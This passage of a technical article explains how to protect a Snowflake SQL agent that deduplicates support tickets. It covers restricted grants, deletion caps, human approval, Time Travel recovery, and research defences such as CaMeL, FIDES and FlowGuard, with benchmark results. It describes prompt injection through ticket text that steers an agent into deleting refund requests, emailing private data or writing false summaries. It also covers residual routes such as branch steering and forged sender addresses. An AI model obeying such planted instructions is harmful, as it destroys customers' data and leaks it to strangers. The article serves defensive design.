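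Fixed queries are less flexible. A manager could not use the query above to find out whether customers who complain about billing later ask for refunds. A programmer would have to write another query for that, and for every other new kind of question. Snowflake allows up to 50 tools on each server and warns that models choose less accurately when there are many tools.

A fixed query can still expose private data. Suppose a tool returns all tickets for a customer number that the model supplies. Planted text could get the model to supply another customer's number, and the call would still be valid. Taking the number from the login instead of from the model prevents this. Several permitted totals can also reveal a secret when combined, as in the tax-office example.

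Programmers can undo this protection by writing a stored procedure that builds a query by pasting in a label's text. The apostrophe in *Can't log in* then breaks the query again, this time inside the database. A procedure that accepts whole queries and runs them with its owner's privileges would be more dangerous than an ordinary query tool with a narrow role.

### Permissions for the ticket pipeline

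The clean-up agent needs to read tickets and remove duplicates. It does not need the DELETE privilege, because a stored procedure can do the deleting with its owner's rights. Apart from access to the MCP server, its agent features and some computing power, these grants are enough:

```sql
GRANT USAGE ON DATABASE support TO ROLE ticket_cleaner;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support.main TO ROLE ticket_cleaner;
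GRANT SELECT ON TABLE support.main.tickets TO ROLE ticket_cleaner;
GRANT USAGE ON PROCEDURE support.main.delete_duplicate(NUMBER, NUMBER)
  TO ROLE ticket_cleaner;
```

The procedure takes the numbers of a duplicate and its original, and runs one statement:

```sql
DELETE FROM tickets USING tickets AS original
WHERE tickets.id = :duplicate_id
  AND original.id = :original_id
  AND original.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
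  AND original.created_at < tickets.created_at;
```

It removes a ticket only if the same customer sent an older one. Support staff who use the chat get a role with the first three grants and no procedure. Managers who can delete tickets in other programs get a read-only ceiling while they use the agent. If the company applies that ceiling to the whole account, it has to give the nightly service account a separate policy, since the ceiling would otherwise block the procedure. The three routes to an unwanted DELETE then look like this:

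| Route | What stops the unwanted DELETE | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The clean-up program passes two ticket numbers to the procedure, so no label becomes part of a query | A misleading label can still group unrelated tickets and lead to a wrong match |
| Ticket | The agent's role cannot run its own DELETE, and the procedure removes one newer ticket at a time | The agent can still delete a ticket that was not a duplicate |
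| Chat | The staff role can only read, and the ceiling holds managers to the same limit | Planted text can cause false answers or disclose what the person asking may read |

The most serious remaining risk comes through tickets. For example, a customer might report a login problem on Monday, ask for a refund on Wednesday and repeat the request on Friday. Only Friday's ticket is a duplicate. A sentence planted in a stranger's ticket could still cause the agent to remove both refund requests as duplicates of Monday's ticket, and the procedure would accept both calls.

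The procedure limits the damage. A customer's first ticket in the table always survives because no older one exists, so customers who wrote only once lose nothing. But in the worst case, every other customer would keep only their oldest ticket. A stricter procedure could require both tickets to have identical text. Ordinary software can check that without a model, but the check would miss reworded complaints, which are the reason for using a model here.

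### Limits on rows, time and cost

A sudden mass deletion is easier to prevent than a single wrong one. If the clean-up usually removes about 40 tickets a night, the procedure can count deletions and block any beyond 100 a night. The count must be kept by the procedure or another program outside the model's control. A timeout is not a substitute, because a database can delete many rows in a few seconds.

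Timeouts matter more for the drain attacks, in which an agent starts an enormous query. The default limit for a single statement is two days, according to Snowflake's *Parameters*. By default, a query also keeps running if the connection drops, so an agent can crash and leave an expensive query running. An administrator can shorten the limit for a particular user, which suits a service account whose queries normally take seconds.

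An agent can run endless small queries without ever reaching that limit. To control their combined cost, Snowflake offers a budget for each run, a budget for an agent's total spending, and credit quotas for individual users. Its cap of 1,000 agent requests a minute does little to stop such an agent, because a run counts as one request however many queries it makes.

The MCP server cuts off the result of an SQL query at 250 KB. This slows theft but doesn't prevent it, because about 10,000 email addresses of 25 characters each would fit in one result, and the agent can run another query for the next batch.

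### Asking a person to confirm

Software can hold a destructive statement until a person approves it. Snowflake's *CoCo CLI Settings* describes an option that requires confirmation for SQL writes even when a user has turned off the coding agent's other prompts. Approval works best when requests for it are rare and the consequence is obvious, as with dropping a table. Supabase expects people to tire of checking frequent requests.

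The form of the question also matters, because someone who sees only `DELETE FROM tickets WHERE id = 4182` cannot tell whether ticket 4182 is a duplicate. The clean-up agent could instead list its proposed pairs overnight. In the morning, an employee would see the two tickets in each pair side by side, with text taken directly from the database instead of the model's summary, and the program would delete only the duplicates the employee approved. An employee could review 40 pairs this way, but 4,000 would be too many.

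Snowflake goes further for a few critical operations and requires two administrators. This feature was still in private preview when the company presented it in June in *Defending Your Enterprise at the Speed of AI* (2026). It covers operations such as mass destruction of data and attempts to switch off recovery features, so it would not normally apply to deleting a ticket.

### Recovering deleted data

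Some wrong deletions will get through, and the company then needs an earlier copy. Snowflake keeps old versions of table data for a set period, a feature called Time Travel. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* explains how to use it. After a DROP, the table's owner can bring the table back with one command:

`UNDROP TABLE tickets;`

UNDROP does not reverse a DELETE, because the table still exists. The company can instead copy the table as it was just before a particular statement:

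```sql
CREATE TABLE tickets_before CLONE tickets
  BEFORE (STATEMENT => '<ID of the first wrong DELETE>');
```

Snowflake's query history marks statements that an agent ran, which helps staff find the right ID. The copy also contains any real duplicates that the agent removed later that night, so staff have to choose which rows to put back.

How long this remains possible depends on the customer's edition and settings:

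| Feature | How far back it reaches | Who can restore data | Who can cut the period short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Travel, Standard Edition | One day | The customer | Anyone who may change the table's settings |
| Time Travel, Enterprise Edition and higher | One day by default, up to 90 days for permanent tables | The customer | Anyone who may change the table's settings |
| Fail-safe | Seven more days after Time Travel ends | Only Snowflake | – |
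| Backup with a retention lock | As long as the customer has chosen, up to ten years | The customer | Nobody |

The seven-day figure for Fail-safe comes from Espresso AI's *Snowflake Time Travel and Fail-safe Storage Cost*, and the ten-year figure comes from Snowflake's announcement of its backups. With the default retention period of one day, if the agent deletes a ticket early on Saturday, the customer can no longer restore it itself by Monday morning. A company that runs unattended deletions should therefore set a longer period if its edition allows one.

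Someone can also turn off Time Travel for a table by setting its period to zero. An account administrator can prevent this by setting a minimum for the whole account, because Snowflake applies the larger of the two values. Dropping a table requires owning it, so the role `ticket_cleaner` could not do that.

Protected backups guard against an attacker or agent with much greater privileges. Snowflake made them generally available in December 2025 (*General availability of WORM backups*, 2025). Once a customer adds a retention lock, neither any role nor Snowflake's support staff can delete a backup before it expires, according to Snowflake's *Backups for disaster recovery and immutable storage*. This kind of lock addresses the problem that PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had when they lost their ordinary backups along with their data. The lock is irreversible, so a customer who chooses too long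 a period has to keep paying for the storage.

Scheduled backups run at most once an hour, so they can miss the newest tickets. They also leave out temporary tables and transient tables, which are cheaper but less protected. Semantic views, which the agent needs to write SQL, are not backed up either, so a company that restores a whole database from a backup may recover its tickets before its agent works again.

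None of these features helps after a disclosure, because restoring a table does not take back data that an attacker has already read. The company can replace stolen passwords and tokens, but not a customer's medical history. Time Travel can make a disclosure worse, because a SELECT can read an earlier version of a table, including rows deleted days ago.

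## Designs that keep untrusted text away from the query writer

The procedure `delete_duplicate` limits the damage a planted ticket can do, but a stranger's text can still cause the clean-up agent to call it for the wrong tickets. To prevent that, a company has to control which text can influence the model when it chooses an action.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six design patterns limits what the agent can do.

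### Options for an SQL agent

One of the paper's case studies is a data agent that uses SQL and Python to answer questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. The attacker may type the question or control the contents of the database.

The main remedy is to plan first. The model writes the query and the analysis program before any data arrives, ordinary software runs them, and no model reads the rows. A planted sentence might appear in a chart label, but it cannot change a query. The case study compares this with three other designs:

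| Design | Attack that remains | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Planted text or a malicious question can cause any query the role allows | None |
| Plan first, and process rows only with generated code | A malicious question, or an attack on any model that later judges the answer | The agent cannot look at the rows and write a better query |
| Isolated environment for the generated Python | Disclosure through the analysis itself | None |
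| Guard models or human approval at each step | Text that gets past the guard or a tired person | False alarms, and delays that grow with the number of queries |

Three of the other patterns would also suit a support desk. In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses among fixed queries and never sees their results. This rules out stored injection, but the model cannot explain the rows they return.

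Another pattern uses a separate model call for each ticket and accepts only a narrow answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers. A malicious ticket can falsify only its own answer. The pattern does not suit questions that require reading many tickets together.

The last of the three designs deals with instructions in the user's own message. The software deletes the message once the model has turned it into a query, so the instructions cannot affect how the model words the reply, though they can still affect the query.

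### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines the two remaining patterns: keeping two models apart, as Willison had proposed in 2023, and having one of them write a complete program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
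2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
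5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a support manager asks for a summary of the day's complaints, to be sent to a colleague called Dana. In simplified form, the planning model might write:

```python
tickets = query_sql("SELECT body FROM tickets WHERE created_at >= CURRENT_DATE")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these complaints", tickets)
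send_email("dana@company.example", summary)
```

If one ticket contains a request to delete other tickets, only the quarantined model reads it. The request may make the summary inaccurate, but it cannot add a DELETE to a program the planning model has already written.

The labels protect against a different attack. If the manager asks for the summary to go to an address mentioned in a ticket, the program already has to send an email, so an attacker only has to supply the address. A policy can block the email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the tickets.

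A query tool needs a policy too, because the *Can't log in* problem returns if the program pastes a value from a ticket into its SQL. The policy could require that the planning model write the text of each query and that untrusted values enter only through placeholders.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the tools' results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided its tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model and design. They switched off the policies on tool calls, so the results show the effect of separating the models:

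| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help, so the benchmark shows little benefit from CaMeL for them. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the choice of attacks. CaMeL should help most against untried attacks, and a fixed set of attacks cannot measure that benefit.

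On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. For a database, the schema already supplies much of this description.

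Switching the policies on costs more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Tasks completed, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

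The policies stopped the last few attacks but also blocked almost half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. The comparison needs some caution because Garby and colleagues developed a rival system and some of the attacked runs did not finish.

Two of the five successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Planning first offered little protection in these cases because the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let the file determine which tools ran.

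*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of protection. They compare a protected agent that must finish without human help with an unprotected one that may do anything, whereas companies usually require a person to approve important actions. An agent that tracks labels needs approval only for calls that break a policy. On AgentDojo, even basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

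### Systems that build on the same idea

Microsoft's FIDES restores some of the step-by-step planning that CaMeL gives up. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system lets the planning model continue after each result but hides untrusted results from it. The planning model can use a quarantined model to extract an answer in a fixed format, or it can open the result and read it. Opening the result marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policies then block consequential actions. After reading complaints, a ticket agent could therefore still run harmless queries but could not delete anything.

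With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies off, attacks succeeded.

Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, tells the planning model about the labels and policies so it can avoid calls they forbid. The model can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If a message lists ten jobs, the person can endorse it once instead of giving ten approvals. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES. However, a person who endorses a long ticket has to notice any sentence an attacker planted in it.

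Protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to an SQL agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator that assigns work to both. The orchestrator put a summary of database rows into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the rows made that agent send an extra email containing private data. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. It reduced successful attacks to zero on all five models.

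Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a plan before any of it runs. A company could require that no path through the plan reaches a deletion without an approval step. If the check finds a path that breaks this rule, the planning model receives it as feedback and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Tracking rows inside the database

These systems track values in the agent's program, but a database can also track which rows contributed to a query's result. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues propose writing policies about this in a language called FlowGuard. Their example for prompt injection assumes that every table has a column called `sanitized`, which is false for text from users until some procedure has checked it. Applied to the tickets, the policy reads:

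```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The function `bool_and` returns true only if every value is true, so the database removes any result row that depends on an unchecked ticket.

To define "depends on", the researchers use provenance polynomials, formulas that record how input rows combine. Multiplication means that a query joined two rows, and addition means that it merged several into one result. If customer c has tickets t₁ and t₂, a query that counts tickets per customer gives a row with this origin:

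`c × t₁ + c × t₂`

A database may reorder the work for speed and produce `c × (t₁ + t₂)` instead. FlowGuard always uses the expanded form, so its decision does not depend on how the database ran the query. If t₂ is unchecked, the customer's row disappears.

Writing out these formulas for every row can slow a query enormously. FlowGuard avoids this by adding the check to the query itself, with an effect like this:

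```sql
SELECT customers.name, COUNT(*)
FROM customers JOIN tickets ON tickets.customer_id = customers.id
GROUP BY customers.name
HAVING bool_and(tickets.sanitized);
```

A simple policy added almost no time to most of the standard analytical queries used to test the prototype. The test measured speed, not resistance to attacks. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports similar results for a successor on five database systems, while methods that record the full origins of data can slow a query by up to 10,000 times.

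The example policy is too strict because it removes a count of unchecked tickets, although a number cannot carry an instruction. It is also too lax because it relies on the procedure that marks text as checked, and no procedure can reliably clean a prompt. A company could mark as safe only values with a fixed format, such as dates and categories, but the model would then never receive the complaints.

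Both versions examine one query at a time, so they can miss text that reaches a model through several steps. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) extend the method by recording an agent's tool calls in tables and checking each new call against them. For example, a policy can require that any product the agent buys come from the user's order history, not from an advertisement in an email.

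Using the open model Qwen3 235B, this system completed 61% of tasks on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark based on AgentDojo, and no attacks succeeded. Nine other defences, including CaMeL, either completed far fewer tasks or let many attacks through. Much of the advantage came from telling the agent which rule it had broken. Compared with no defence, this feedback raised the completion rate by 6.5 points, while stopping at the first violation lowered it by 36.2 points.

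The zero is not a guarantee. Some AgentDyn documents contain both a planted instruction and information the task requires, so the system cannot decide how to handle them by origin alone. It instead asks a model whether the text contains instructions, which makes the system partly a guard model. Another model wrote most of the policies, and some were too strict.

### The nightly clean-up under CaMeL

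The clean-up suits CaMeL because the steps are the same every night. The company gives the planning model a standing request to remove duplicates, the schema and a description of `delete_duplicate`, but no tickets. A simplified program might look like this:

```python
pairs = query_sql("""
  SELECT later.id AS later_id, earlier.id AS earlier_id,
         later.body AS later_body, earlier.body AS earlier_body
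  FROM tickets AS later JOIN tickets AS earlier
    ON earlier.customer_id = later.customer_id
   AND earlier.created_at < later.created_at
  WHERE later.created_at >= CURRENT_DATE - 1""")

for pair in pairs:
    same = ask_quarantined_model("Do these report the same problem?",
                                 pair.later_body, pair.earlier_body, bool)
    if same:
        delete_duplicate(pair.later_id, pair.earlier_id)
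```

Each night, the system then works as follows:

1. The interpreter runs the query, which pairs each new ticket with older ones from the same customer.
2. It labels the ticket numbers as trusted, because the database generated them, and the ticket texts as untrusted.
3. For each pair, a fresh call to the quarantined model compares the two texts. The interpreter accepts only true or false.
4. If the answer is true, the policy checks that both numbers came from the same row of the query's result.
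5. The procedure deletes the newer ticket.

With the earlier agent, a sentence in one customer's ticket could cause the deletion of another customer's refund requests. Here, the quarantined model reads only one customer's tickets in each comparison, so a planted sentence can affect only the tickets of the customer who wrote it. This comes close to David C's rule that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges.

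The program needs one model call per pair of tickets, which becomes expensive for customers with many. It also cannot recognise duplicates sent from different accounts. The daytime chat would lose more, because an agent investigating why refunds rose in March has to look at one result before it can decide what to query next.

### Where the guarantee stops

Under CaMeL's formal guarantee, untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, but it can decide which of the existing branches runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation. In the clean-up, the text of two tickets decides whether a deletion happens. A policy that blocked every deletion that depends on customers' text would also block the correct ones. A mistake by the quarantined model therefore puts the customer's other tickets at risk, even when every component works as designed.

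The labels also have to be right. If the support desk assigns emails to customers by the sender's address, a stranger could forge the address, and the program would pair the stranger's text with the customer's real tickets. The interpreter would not block this, because it would be applying its policy correctly to the wrong customer number.

The tracking software can contain errors as well. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted values as trusted once a program had inserted them into a longer string. Programs often build database queries this way. CaMeL also labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If a secret value causes the program to skip a change, the unchanged variable reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label.

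Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of error. Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the details in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the details were supposed to come from that file, tracking their origin could not distinguish the false request from a real one. Without permission to use untrusted text in this way, the agent resisted the attack but could not do the task.

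An attacker can cause a false answer without getting the system to take any forbidden action. CaMeL would keep the job board's planted advertisement from changing a query, but the quarantined model could still be misled by it and report that there were no jobs. Ordinary code could avoid this problem by listing the advertisements word for word. But a manager who wants a summary of 300 complaints needs a model to read them, and any of the customers can try to influence what it writes.
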